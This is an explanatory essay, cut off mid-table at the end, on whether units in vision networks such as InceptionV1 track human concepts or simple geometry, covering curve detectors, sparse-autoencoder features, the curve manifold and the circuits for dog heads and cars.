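# Whether Neural Network Features Track Human Concepts or Simple Geometry

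## What it means for a feature to track a concept

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture's pixels and puts out a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "dog", "school bus" or "teapot". Engineers choose the network's layout and feed it labelled pictures. A training procedure then adjusts millions of numerical weights until the scores are mostly right, so nobody writes the rules that connect pixels to labels. Researchers who examine a trained network find parts that respond strongly to pictures of dog heads, wheels or curved lines, and they tend to name each part after what those pictures show, such as "dog-head detector" or "curve detector".

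The label "dog head detector" for part of a network is a hypothesis. That part may instead respond to something simpler that accompanies dog heads in the training pictures, such as fur, or two dark spots above a third. The difference matters for predicting how the network will handle unfamiliar pictures. It matters more when someone uses the learned feature as a goal for another system, and the question then becomes one of AI safety.

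### From pixels to activations

A network's first layer takes the pixels as input, and each later layer takes the previous layer's outputs. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and, in the most common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 give an activation of 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with three negative weights gets a negative total from the same inputs, so its activation is zero.

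A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights, perhaps three by three, at every position in the image. This grid is called a filter, and the map of activations it produces is called a channel. Some researchers call the whole map a neuron, while others use that word for a single position in it, and the word "unit" covers both.

A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect its activation, and it grows with depth. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its size for a plain stack of layers. Three layers of three-by-three filters give a field 7 pixels across if each filter moves one position at a time, and 15 pixels across if each moves two. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that, in an idealised stack, a pixel's influence falls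 off from the centre of the field like a bell curve. The width of the region with substantial influence, called the effective receptive field, grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field grows in proportion to the number of layers. If a unit's effective field covers only a patch of a dog's flank, the unit cannot be responding to the dog's outline and should not be labelled as if it were.

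A vision transformer has no such built-in limit. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a design that cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers (a vector), adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front. In each layer, an attention step updates every vector with a weighted mix of information from all the others, and a small ordinary network then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the classifier computes its answer from the class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in the lowest layers some attention steps reached across most of the image while others stayed local, and that the distance increased in deeper layers.

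Five networks, or families of networks, come up again and again in this research:

- InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a convolutional classifier from Google whose layers run filters of several sizes side by side.
- VGG-16 is a plain convolutional stack with sixteen layers of weights.
- ResNet-50 is a fifty-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it.
- CLIP, from OpenAI, learns to match pictures with their captions.
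- DINO, from Facebook's AI researchers, learns without labels, by producing similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. It often uses a vision transformer.

The classifiers are usually trained on ImageNet, whose standard version has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. About a hundred of the classes are dog breeds, which is one reason dogs appear so often below.

Researchers treat the activations of a layer's units as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in this activation space is a set of weights over the units, and an image's activation along the direction is the weighted sum of its unit activations. A single unit is the direction in which that unit's weight is 1 and the rest are 0. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an essay on how to visualize what units respond to, gives an example in which adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit produces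 a direction that a black-and-white mosaic activates most strongly.

The word "geometry" can mislead here because it has two meanings. In the question of whether features track concepts or simple geometry, it refers to the arrangement of light and dark in the picture, such as edges, curves and corners. It can also refer to structure in a network's activation space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a "geometric structure" in that space whose activation predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. A direction that responded only to dogs would be geometric by that definition, but this would leave open whether it responded to edges in the picture.

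### Detectors and correlates

The central difficulty is distinguishing "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from "an object detector". This standard wording comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about the insides of InceptionV1, which notes that people who argue about meaningful features often lack clear language for the difference. The essay gives the example of a unit for fur texture and a unit for dog bodies, which could have activations that rise and fall together across a whole dataset and still be importantly different features.

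A single preferred image can give the wrong idea of what a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* describes unit 143 in mixed4a, a middle layer of InceptionV1. Its preferred image shows eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that it responds to the tops of dog heads. But when the search had to produce several different preferred images, some had no eyes and one had edges curving upward. The images had mainly fur texture in common. A photograph of a spoon also activated the unit, because the spoon was close enough to dog fur in colour and texture.

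Let f(x) be the activation of a feature on picture x, and let C(x) be 1 if the concept applies to x and 0 otherwise. The feature tracks the concept on a given population of pictures if there is a threshold t such that, for nearly every picture in that population, f(x) > t exactly when C(x) = 1. Tracking a concept on one population doesn't imply tracking it on another. Training doesn't guarantee this either, because it can only penalise errors on pictures in the training data. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) makes the same point about whole networks, arguing that the training objective determines the best possible answer only for inputs that have some chance of occurring.

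In a toy example, the training set contains images of dogs on grass and teapots on tables. One candidate feature responds to a dog's body, another to fur texture and a third to grass.

| Picture | In training? | Dog present? | Dog body | Fur texture | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | yes | yes | high | high | high |
| Teapot on a table | yes | no | low | low | low |
| Dog on snow | no | yes | high | high | low |
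| Empty grass | no | no | low | low | high |
| Fur coat | no | no | low | high | low |

On the training pictures, all three features detect dogs perfectly. On the new pictures, the grass feature is wrong twice and the fur feature once. The dog on snow shows that the grass feature does not track dogs, but only the coat distinguishes the fur feature from the dog feature. Even a perfect score on all five rows would not show that a feature tracks dogs. A unit that responds whenever at least two of the three properties are present gets every row right, but it would also respond to a fur coat lying on a lawn.

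Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, bring a version of this problem from Jerry Fodor's philosophy of mind to machine learning. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and also when the person sees a horse in poor light. If the state stands for whatever causes it, then it stands for "dog, or horse in poor light", and the horse case is not a mistake, although we would naturally call it one. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The same problem arises with the spoon, which is a false alarm if unit 143 is a dog detector but a correct response if it is a fur detector. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly includes the possibility of error in its definition of representation. Activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information,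 and the activations could misrepresent the property.

Landau and Keren try to solve this problem by appealing to function, meaning what the rest of the system does with the state. That helps, but if later layers use unit 143 mainly as evidence for dogs, an account based on function might count it as a poor representation of dogs, even though fur activates it. Someone who wants to predict the network's behaviour on coats and spoons needs to know what activates the unit.

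### Four tests

Researchers test a label in four main ways. Measuring selectivity takes the least work. They run many pictures through the network and check how much more strongly the unit responds to the labelled class than to others. A feature can pass this test without tracking the labelled concept. The grass feature in the table, for example, is perfectly selective for dogs as long as all the pictures come from the training set.

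To test whether a unit has a causal effect, researchers change its activation, often to zero, and measure how the output changes. Barez and colleagues break this effect down into three quantities. Necessity is the share of performance lost when the unit is removed. If a network recognises 80% of dogs normally and 60% without the unit, necessity is 1 − 60/80, or 0.25. Sufficiency is the share of performance that remains when only that unit works normally. Specificity is the share of the intervention's total effect that falls on the behaviour under study. Feucht and Bau describe a VGG-16 scene classifier in which removing a single "snow" unit lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. That is a large drop for one unit. It is good evidence that the network uses the unit but much weaker evidence that the unit responds to snow, because removing a detector of large white areas would also lower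 accuracy on ski resorts.

Distribution shift directly tests whether a feature detects a concept or only correlates with it. The researcher finds or makes pictures in which the concept and the things that usually accompany it appear separately, as in the lower rows of the table. Freiesleben's example is a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A few pictures of huskies on different ground would be enough to expose it, but the researcher would first have to suspect that the snow mattered.

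The remaining test is to optimise the input, usually by feature visualisation. This method starts from an image of random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would change the unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. In principle, everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so things that merely tend to appear alongside the cause should drop out. In practice, without constraints, the image is dominated by fine, meaningless patterns to which the unit responds strongly. Researchers therefore penalise fine-grained noise, shift and rotate the image slightly between steps so that only robust patterns survive, or confine the search to images that a second network, trained on real pictures, can generate. Stronger constraints give more recognisable images, but *Feature Visualization* notes that with a second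 network it may be unclear which parts of the image come from the unit under study.

A unit can pass any one of these tests and fail another. It can be highly selective but have almost no causal effect, because later layers don't use its output or other units compensate for its loss. It can have a large effect on dog recognition but detect fur rather than dogs. It can respond to dogs on both grass and snow but also respond to a fur coat. And a unit that responds as expected to every photograph tested may still reach its highest activation on an image that looks like static.

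The optimisation test can also mislead in the opposite direction, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed by construction. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 containing a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during feature visualisation. The circuit's output unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet barely moved, from 69.1% to 68.7%. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit. Their other finding is more troubling: in unmodified networks, too, visualisations pass through largely different units than natural images do. I̶t̶ 

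is possible for an image to take an unusual route through the network and still depict the right property, so this weakens the test without voiding it. Barez and colleagues, who propose five dimensions for judging claims about a network's internals, hold that no single one of them suffices.

### Learned concepts and single units

If a unit fails a test for a concept, the network might lack the concept or might represent it elsewhere. Freiesleben, a philosopher at the University of Tübingen, distinguishes these possibilities. On his account, part of a network represents a learned concept if it meets two requirements: it activates for instances of the concept (selectivity), and removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction (causal effect).

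Freiesleben finds the evidence that networks learn human concepts to be mixed. One point in favour is that engineers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, which would not work if all its features were quirks of one dataset. Researchers also look for concepts as directions in a network's activations. They collect pictures with and without a concept, find the boundary that best separates the activations for the two sets, and check whether moving across that boundary changes the network's predictions. Such experiments indicate that a classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines. But a direction, like a detector, may track something that merely correlates with the concept. If basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, Freiesleben points out, the "basketball" direction may be a direction for orange.

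Adversarial examples, pictures with small alterations that cause large errors, are evidence for the other side. Noise too faint for a person to notice can change a classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon", so the prediction must depend on cues that people don't use. Freiesleben, following earlier work by Ilyas and colleagues, thinks many of these cues are reliable. A texture typical of sweaters, for example, does predict sweaters, though people go by other cues. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that useful non-human concepts far outnumber useful human ones.

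He is more critical of the claim that single units represent human concepts. In an influential study that matched units to regions people had marked in pictures, even the best example units overlapped with those regions by no more than 30%, and a 4% overlap was enough for a unit to be labeled. Up to 37 units in one ResNet were labeled "airplane". In follow-up work, removing units reduced performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Other experiments found that training a network to have less selective units could improve its accuracy.

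This seems a strong case against the view that each unit represents one concept, but a weaker case against the units having anything to do with airplanes. If 37 units carry overlapping information, removing one of them should do little, whatever it detects. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 would also do little, but this is an inference. Feucht and Bau report, however, that in a network that generates pictures of churches, switching off twenty "tree" units together erased more than half of the tree pixels. Freiesleben's argument is about single units and, as he intends, does not apply to directions.

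Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. "Edge" and "curve" meet that standard just as "dog" does, so a feature can be both geometric and human-meaningful. Some geometric features had no everyday name until researchers found them. Olah and colleagues describe units in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth areas on the other. The units baffled them at first, but this contrast is a sensible cue for the boundary of an object against a blurred background. The label "curve" can be right or wrong for a unit, just as "dog" is wrong for a unit that detects fur.

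## Curve detectors as a tested case of a geometric feature

Ten units in InceptionV1 have probably been studied more closely than any others in a vision network. A team at OpenAI expected to understand them in a week but spent months on them. The units are in an early layer, mixed3b, and emerged from training without anyone designing them. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries that bulge in a particular direction and have a radius of around 60 pixels.

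Curves made a good test case. Most researchers accept that the first layer of a vision network contains edge detectors, but many doubt that later units detect ears or cars. A curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, so an experimenter can produce any number of them with known size and orientation. Curve detectors are in early enough layers that a person can trace their connections back to the pixels.

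The phrase "curve detector" runs together several claims, and the team separated four of them:

- Causality: the curve itself raises the activation, as opposed to something that accompanies curves.
- Generality: the unit responds to curves over a wide range of radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: the unit has no meaningful second function.
- Family: the units together cover every orientation.

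These can come apart. A unit that responded to curves and also to cat faces would pass on causality and fail on purity.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for calling these units curve detectors. Four compare inputs with responses, by optimising an image to activate a unit, looking at the photographs that activate it, showing it artificial curves, and rotating a curve to see which unit responds at each angle. The other three are based on the weights, and cover how earlier units produce the response, how later units use it, and whether a curve detector written by hand behaves the same way.

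### The clock problem

Optimising an image to activate any of the ten units produces curves. Curves still appear when the optimisation must produce several different images, the same requirement that revealed the fur in unit 143. This is good evidence that curves cause the highest activations, but it does not show what the units respond to at ordinary activation levels.

The team then turned to photographs. Because some of the work was manual, they concentrated on one unit, number 379 in the layer, or 3b:379. Its activation is above zero in only 11% of cases across the dataset. Before the network replaces negative totals with zero, the unit's average total is about −200, and positive values become exponentially rarer as they get larger. The strongest activations come from curves like the one in the optimised image, and weak activations come from curves that are too flat or slightly misaligned.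 Straight lines and some curves about 45° off produce totals near zero. Curves turned further than that produce the most negative totals, so these curves suppress the unit more than the absence of a curve does.

Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so someone who judged the unit by its top images could reasonably have named it a clock detector. The activation wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it is a single number for a whole image patch and doesn't indicate which part of the patch produced it.

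To find which part of a photograph activated a curve detector, the team used attribution, which multiplies each activation in the previous layer by its weight to get that unit's contribution to the detector's total input. The team then applied feature visualisation to these contributions, producing an image of what the contributing units respond to at each position. In the photographs that strongly activated the detector, the contributions came from the curves.

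That settles which part of a clock matters, if the earlier units are labeled correctly. But an image built from line units and early curve units will tend to contain lines and curves whatever the photograph shows. Drawn curves are a cleaner test because they show an arc on a plain background, without the clock.

Clocks may also rank so high because curve units respond slightly more when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, an effect the team calls combing. Nobody has established why this happens. One proposal is that curves in the modern world often come with such lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock's rim. Another is that combing is a useless side effect of how the network constructs lines. Either way, a clock face is an especially good stimulus for these units, and "curve" is a slightly loose description of what they respond to best.

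### Sorting 800 images by hand

One member of the team sorted more than 800 images into four groups without seeing their activations. The groups were curve, imperfect curve, opposing curve (more than 45° off) and unrelated. He sampled a fixed number of images from each band of activation so that the rare strong responses would be well represented. The groups separated fairly cleanly by activation.

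Still, the unit activated on many images that he had not labelled as curves or imperfect curves. Attribution showed faint curves in many of these. He had found faint curves hard to judge because he began to see afterimages after hundreds of images. The team concluded that in such cases the unit detects curves better than a person does. This may be right, but the argument is slightly uncomfortable because the team settled disagreements between the person and the unit in the unit's favour, using images made from the unit's own inputs.

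Another worry is that the unit seems to miss most curves. Clean, strong responses are so rare that they are invisible on a plot of how often each activation level occurs. Weak and zero activations are so much more common that most of the examples hand-labelled as curves fall among them. The team thinks labelling errors explain at least part of this, because even a tiny error rate among the huge number of inactive cases would produce many false "curves", so it did not report recall, the share of all curves that the unit detects.

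They instead weighted each activation by its size. The unit's expected activation is the sum of a × p(a) over all activation levels a, where p(a) is how often that level occurs. An activation of 800 that occurs once in a thousand cases contributes 0.8, the same as an activation of 8 that occurs once in ten. The contribution from each kind of image is a rough measure of how much that kind influences later layers. Curves and imperfect curves contribute 55% of the total.

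The team attributes the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. The figure is therefore consistent with a pure curve detector but doesn't prove that the unit is one. The better evidence for purity is that nobody found a specific second stimulus that activates the unit. Olah and colleagues accept that the seven arguments don't rule out such a stimulus, and claim only that it would have to be rare or weak.

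### Drawn curves, corners and a weakness

Photographs contain few clean curves, and these aren't labelled with their orientation or radius, so the team drew curves and varied both. Some of the drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, and the units responded to a wide range of radii.

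Because of this tolerance, the units also respond partially to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, in a narrow band of orientations. They might therefore respond to any shape that happens to line up with them. To check, the team drew corners made of two straight lines. A unit responded when either line lay along the tangent of its curve, and most strongly when both did, because the corner then came closest to matching the curve. When the team rounded the corner in stages, the peak response rose at each stage. This pattern suggests that the units detect arcs and respond more weakly to parts of an arc.

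The team tested the claim about the family by rotating photographs that activated one unit. As a photograph turned, that unit's response fell off in a bell shape while the response of the unit for the next orientation rose. The ten units cover 360°, so their preferred orientations are 36° apart on average, though not evenly spaced.

The drawings also showed that barely visible changes to a curve could move the activation by several standard deviations. In maps of activation against orientation and curvature, the region of strong response broke up into wisps. The team saw the same fragility in edge detectors as early as the network's second layer, and expected changes to individual pixels to reveal greater fragility, since these drawings varied only two properties. "Curve detector" therefore describes well how the unit responds across many curves, but doesn't reliably predict its response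 to any one of them. By the threshold test in the previous section, 3b:379 tracks curves of its orientation only if the population of pictures allows for some near-identical pairs on opposite sides of the threshold.

### How the network builds a curve

The weights show where these responses come from. The first layers contain small oriented edge detectors and colour-contrast units, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, traced how contrast units feed line units. A line unit receives positive weights from units that respond to a colour change across the line, whatever the hues, and negative weights from units that respond to a colour change along it. The line unit therefore responds to a boundary between any two colours.

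Curve detectors develop gradually across layers. In the third convolutional layer, some units respond to several small arcs nested inside each other, and others to a line with short lines sticking out of it. One layer later, in mixed3a, some units respond to single curves. They resemble the curve detectors in later layers, but they also respond weakly to a curve facing the opposite way, a response the team calls an echo.

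The ten units in mixed3b take their input mainly from these early curve units and from line units. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early unit to each later one, with one weight for each relative position. If the two units have similar orientations, the positive weights form an arc shaped like the later unit's curve, and the weights around it are zero or slightly negative. Near any point, a large arc looks like a small arc with the same tangent, so the later unit adds up evidence for small arcs along the path a large one would follow.

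If the early unit has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. This probably explains why the units in mixed3b have no echoes, since a curve facing the wrong way now lowers the total. When two orientations are similar but not identical, the weights are often larger at the end of the arc where they match better. (The published grids are a slight simplification, as they multiply out two successive steps and leave out the replacement of negative values with zero between them.)

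Curve detectors for different orientations have similar weights, rotated to match. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues compared four curve units at right angles to each other and found that turning one unit's grid of weights by 90° gives approximately the next unit's grid, so an explanation of one unit also applies to the others. They also tested whether curve detectors would form in a new network in which half the units had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. The network classified images very badly, but its mixed3b layer contained sets of curve detectors, along with boundary detectors and detectors for fur parting in a given direction. Only the appearance of curve detectors counts as a confirmed prediction, because the design guaranteed that there would be rotated copies but not that they would detect curves.

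Later layers combine curve units into detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, which are sensible uses for a curve detector. Some units in these layers are harder to classify as detecting either geometry or objects. Unit 406 in mixed4a, the next layer, seems to respond to upward-facing curves and, unexpectedly, to curves at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans at an angle. The team prefers to describe it as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, but acknowledges that the choice between a shape and a real-world object is partly a judgement call. Testing the unit on pictures of coins or wheels at the same tilt would help to decide.

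### Writing the detector by hand

If this account of the wiring is correct, someone should be able to build a working curve detector from it alone. The team tried this. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, building up to curve detectors. The person setting the weights did not look at the originals. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the artificial curve detectors on drawn curves and found that they approximated InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations.

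The circuit has about 50,000 weights, so a match would be very unlikely if the explanation were wrong in its main points. The match shows that the mechanism the team described is enough to produce the observed response to clean curves. But the hand-written version was less robust to colour and texture than the original, so of the four claims, the match supports generality the least. It also doesn't show that the original units do nothing else. Olah and colleagues report many smaller weights in the natural circuit whose role they don't understand, and these could carry out a rare second function.

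Olah and colleagues reported similar curve units in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a residual network, but described this evidence as anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) has since studied curve features more systematically in a very different design. It ran the drawn-curve test on features from the second layer of a vision transformer. Each curve feature responded at a specific angle, and together they covered the full circle. The paper also describes a first-layer feature for L-shaped corners that responds only if the corner fits properly inside one of the transformer's image patches. "Corner" is therefore too broad a label for this feature, even though it responds only to corners.

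### The missing orientations

The claim that the ten units cover every orientation needs qualification, because a plot of their responses around the circle has two large gaps near the top and smaller ones near the bottom. Other units, called "double curve" units, respond to curves at two quite different orientations and partly fill the gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, re-examined the layer using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Some of the directions she found closely matched the known curve units. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to curves at orientations where no unit did. She used the original team's drawn curves, so the new features passed the same test of orientation and radius as the old units.

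Gorton also examined one of the double curve units, 3b:359. The SAE split it mainly into a detector for each of the two curves and a third feature that still responded to both. She suspected that the third feature was a failure of the method and trained two more SAEs with a heavier penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. This would be expected if the network stores two separate curve features and the unit happens to take part in both. In another case, an SAE split a unit for boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. A researcher looking only at that unit could have had trouble telling whether it detected a shape or a texture.

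Gorton called her paper a very early report, and it gives examples but no systematic count. Her main SAE for this layer covered only one of the layer's parallel branches, the one with five-by-five filters, because she assumed each feature would stay within a branch. Later experiments on the whole layer showed that this assumption was wrong, since even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in that branch. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the error probably matters less for them than for other features.

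### One loop in place of many detectors

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the ten curve units and the additional curve features an SAE finds in the gaps between them are partial views of a single thing. They argue that asking how many curve features the network has is therefore a question that has misled people. Nick Cammarata, who did much of the original work on the curve units, co-wrote the paper.

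As a drawn curve turns slowly through 360°, the network's activations change smoothly and return to their starting values, so the corresponding point in activation space traces a closed loop. Fel and colleagues call this loop the curve manifold, a manifold being a continuous surface or line within a larger space. Any smoothly responding network would trace some loop, so their finding is that a single learned component captures it. They used a block-sparse featurizer, a relative of the SAE that switches whole groups of directions on and off together. One group of 16 directions stayed active at every orientation and reconstructed the loop as a connected whole.

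They then asked how the loop encodes orientation. Write θ for the orientation of the drawn curve and m(θ) for the group's contribution to the activations, measured from its average. Because m repeats every 360°, it is a sum of harmonics:

m(θ) = Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3, ...

Each a_ω and b_ω is a vector in activation space, and each pair spans a plane. As the curve makes one full turn, the ω-th term goes around its plane ω times. A harmonic's share of the variance is its |a_ω|² + |b_ω|² divided by the total over all harmonics. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12%, or 89% together.

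The first harmonic distinguishes all directions. The second has the same value when a curve is rotated by 180°, so it encodes the curve's axis but not which way the curve bulges. The third repeats every 120°. Fel and colleagues use the second harmonic to explain why some families of units in InceptionV1 repeat every 180°. Olah and colleagues had attributed that repetition to symmetry, since a straight line looks the same after a 180° rotation. The explanations are compatible because a response with that symmetry has no first-harmonic component.

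Any periodic response can be written as a sum of harmonics, so finding some higher ones proves little. To check that these were real, Fel and colleagues fed the same group an artificial input containing only the first harmonic plus random noise as strong as the rest of the real response. The second and third harmonics then each held about 0.04% of the variance, hundreds of times less than in the real data. The exact percentages depend on the method. In the network's raw response to the curves, before the featurizer, the first three harmonics held 44%, 26% and 17% of the variance, so the featurizer makes the loop look closer to a plain circle than it is.

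The harmonics help to explain how one smooth loop can look like a set of separate detectors. A unit's activation is the position of the point along one axis of the space. If the loop had only its first harmonic, every unit would follow a cosine and respond to half of all orientations. Suppose instead that along some unit's axis the first three harmonics have equal size and peak together. The sum is

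cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ = cos 2θ (1 + 2 cos θ),

which falls from 3 at the peak to zero at 45° on either side and, apart from a tiny bump near 130°, never rises above zero again. That is roughly how 3b:379 behaves. Along a different direction in the same space, the peak comes at a different orientation, so it isn't surprising that an SAE could find detectors in the gaps.

Fel and colleagues go further and say that having many SAE features is an artefact. Training penalizes an SAE for each direction it uses at once. Describing a point on a circle exactly takes two directions, but one is close enough if it points nearby, so the SAE does best by learning many directions and using each for a short arc. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found the same tiling in other continuous features, such as the days of the week.

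A toy experiment gives this explanation some support. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the training loss could keep falling as the SAEs used dozens of directions, each covering a smaller arc. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the tiling stopped and extra directions soon brought no benefit. Real responses to curves vary in strength, which resembles the second case, yet Gorton's SAE features tile the orientations. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case describes real networks.

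The objection that features are artefacts applies more to the SAE features than to the ten units, because researchers add an SAE afterwards, whereas the units are part of InceptionV1 and the weights of later layers connect to them. Unit 3b:379 still responds to curves of a certain orientation, and the clocks, the corners and the wiring are evidence for that whatever the shape of the larger structure. But this unit alone is not the network's representation of curves. A threshold on its activation can at best show whether a curve near one orientation is present, and reading off the orientation itself takes several units together. In the block-sparse description, the overall strength of the group indicates how strongly a curve is present, and the position on the loop separately indicates which way it faces.

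The loop does not yet have the kind of support the units have. Fel and colleagues describe their InceptionV1 analysis as purely statistical. They did not move activations around the loop and check whether the circle and spiral detectors in later layers changed to match. That experiment would show whether the network uses orientation as one continuous quantity.

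## How dog heads and cars are built from simpler parts

A dog-head unit computes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units, the earliest of which respond to edges and colours. It could therefore be just a larger template, with eyes in one place, a snout in another and fur around them. On ordinary photographs, a template may respond the same way as a detector that tracks the concept. Their responses should differ when the head turns, when something hides part of it, or when the right parts appear in an arrangement that no dog has.

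Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 builds its units for dog heads and cars. They argue mainly from the weights, because test images of dogs are much harder to draw or render than test images of curves.

### A useful feature without a name

Some of the intermediate parts are things that few people would have thought to look for. One example is the units mentioned earlier that respond to fine detail beside a smooth area, which researchers call high-low frequency detectors. InceptionV1 has fifteen of them in mixed3a, the layer before the one that contains the ten curve detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) lists photographs that activate them strongly, such as a microphone's metal lattice or a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. Boundaries often activate these units, but "boundary detector" would be the wrong label because they also respond where the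 brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen, although no object ends there.

A high-low frequency detector takes input from two groups of earlier units, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse textures, both largely regardless of orientation. On one side of the detector's window, the weights from the fine-texture group are positive and those from the coarse-texture group are negative. On the other side, the signs are reversed. The detector's orientation comes entirely from this arrangement.

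In the next layer, mixed3b:345, a unit that detects vertical boundaries, has positive weights from high-low frequency detectors along a vertical line. It responds about equally whichever side has the finer texture, and it also takes input from edge and colour-contrast detectors. Negative weights from high-low frequency detectors can make a unit respond less when the texture changes where an object should be continuous.

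A person can therefore say exactly what these units respond to, how the network computes it and what it is useful for, even if they had no concept for it before. Photographers use the word "bokeh" for the blur in an out-of-focus background, but not for the contrast.

Besides InceptionV1, the feature appears in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, between 29% and 33% of the way through their layers. In 2020 Olah and colleagues reported that some neuroscientists had suggested brains might contain such detectors too. Ding, Tran and colleagues have since found something similar in mice, described in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). They trained a network to predict how neurons in the visual cortex of mice respond to pictures, used it to generate very different images that should all excite a given neuron, and showed these to the same mice.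 Many neurons had a divided receptive field, in which one part responded to any crop of a certain texture and the other only to a fixed pattern. In about three-quarters of neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed-pattern part.

Ding and colleagues say that this "closely parallels" the artificial detectors, but the match is partial. Swapping a neuron's preferred texture for one preferred by another neuron reduced the first neuron's response by about a quarter, so the particular texture matters, whereas the fine-texture group in InceptionV1 seems to respond to fine detail in general.

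### Dog heads facing left and right

InceptionV1's dog-head circuit spans four layers. Three of them contain two mirrored paths, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Units in each path excite later units in the same path and inhibit those in the other, so evidence that a dog faces left counts against its facing right. In the last step, a unit takes positive weights from both paths and responds to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

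Within each path, a unit for a head with a neck has positive weights from the head units only on the side where the head of a dog facing that way would be. In the final step, left-facing heads excite the unit in a region that extends from the centre in one direction, and right-facing heads excite it in a region that extends in another, so the snout can end up at the same point in both cases.

Olah and colleagues were surprised that training produced this solution, because a cruder one was available. A unit could add up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they appeared. It would pass a test of pose invariance, since it would respond to dogs facing either way, but it would also respond to a jumble of parts. The circuit is more selective because it checks the positions of parts before merging the poses. It isn't perfectly selective, since parts of heads also influence the later units through connections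 that bypass the two paths.

Before the merger, the units look like templates. The final unit looks like two templates joined by "or", and joining templates does not obviously produce a concept. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes the same pattern in the network's second layer, where units respond to an edge whichever side is darker because they add up inputs from detectors for both cases. This invariance is limited to the cases that the weights include, but with enough cases, the difference from a concept might stop mattering in practice. A good test would be a pose that is rare in the training photographs, such as a dog's head seen from directly above. Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles, which could produce such a pose.

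The evidence is mixed on whether the circuit rejects impossible arrangements. Since the two paths inhibit each other, signs of left-facing and right-facing heads in the same place should partly cancel. But feature visualisation of the final unit produces a dog head with impossible geometry, so the unit must respond strongly to at least one arrangement that no dog has. Editing the weights to remove the inhibition between the paths would test the account of the circuit directly, because two-way heads should then activate the unit more. Olah and colleagues announced such a test in their essay but had not yet done it.

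### Wheels below and windows above

In mixed4c, several layers after the curve detectors, a single unit responds to cars. Wheel units excite it at the bottom of its input window and inhibit it at the top, while units for car windows do the reverse.

In a toy version with made-up numbers, each part has a weight of +2 in its proper place and −2 in the wrong one. The output is the total minus 1, or zero if that result is negative.

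| Picture | Total | Activation | Car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car seen from the side | 2 + 2 − 1 | 3 | yes |
| Car with its wheels behind a hedge | 2 − 1 | 1 | yes |
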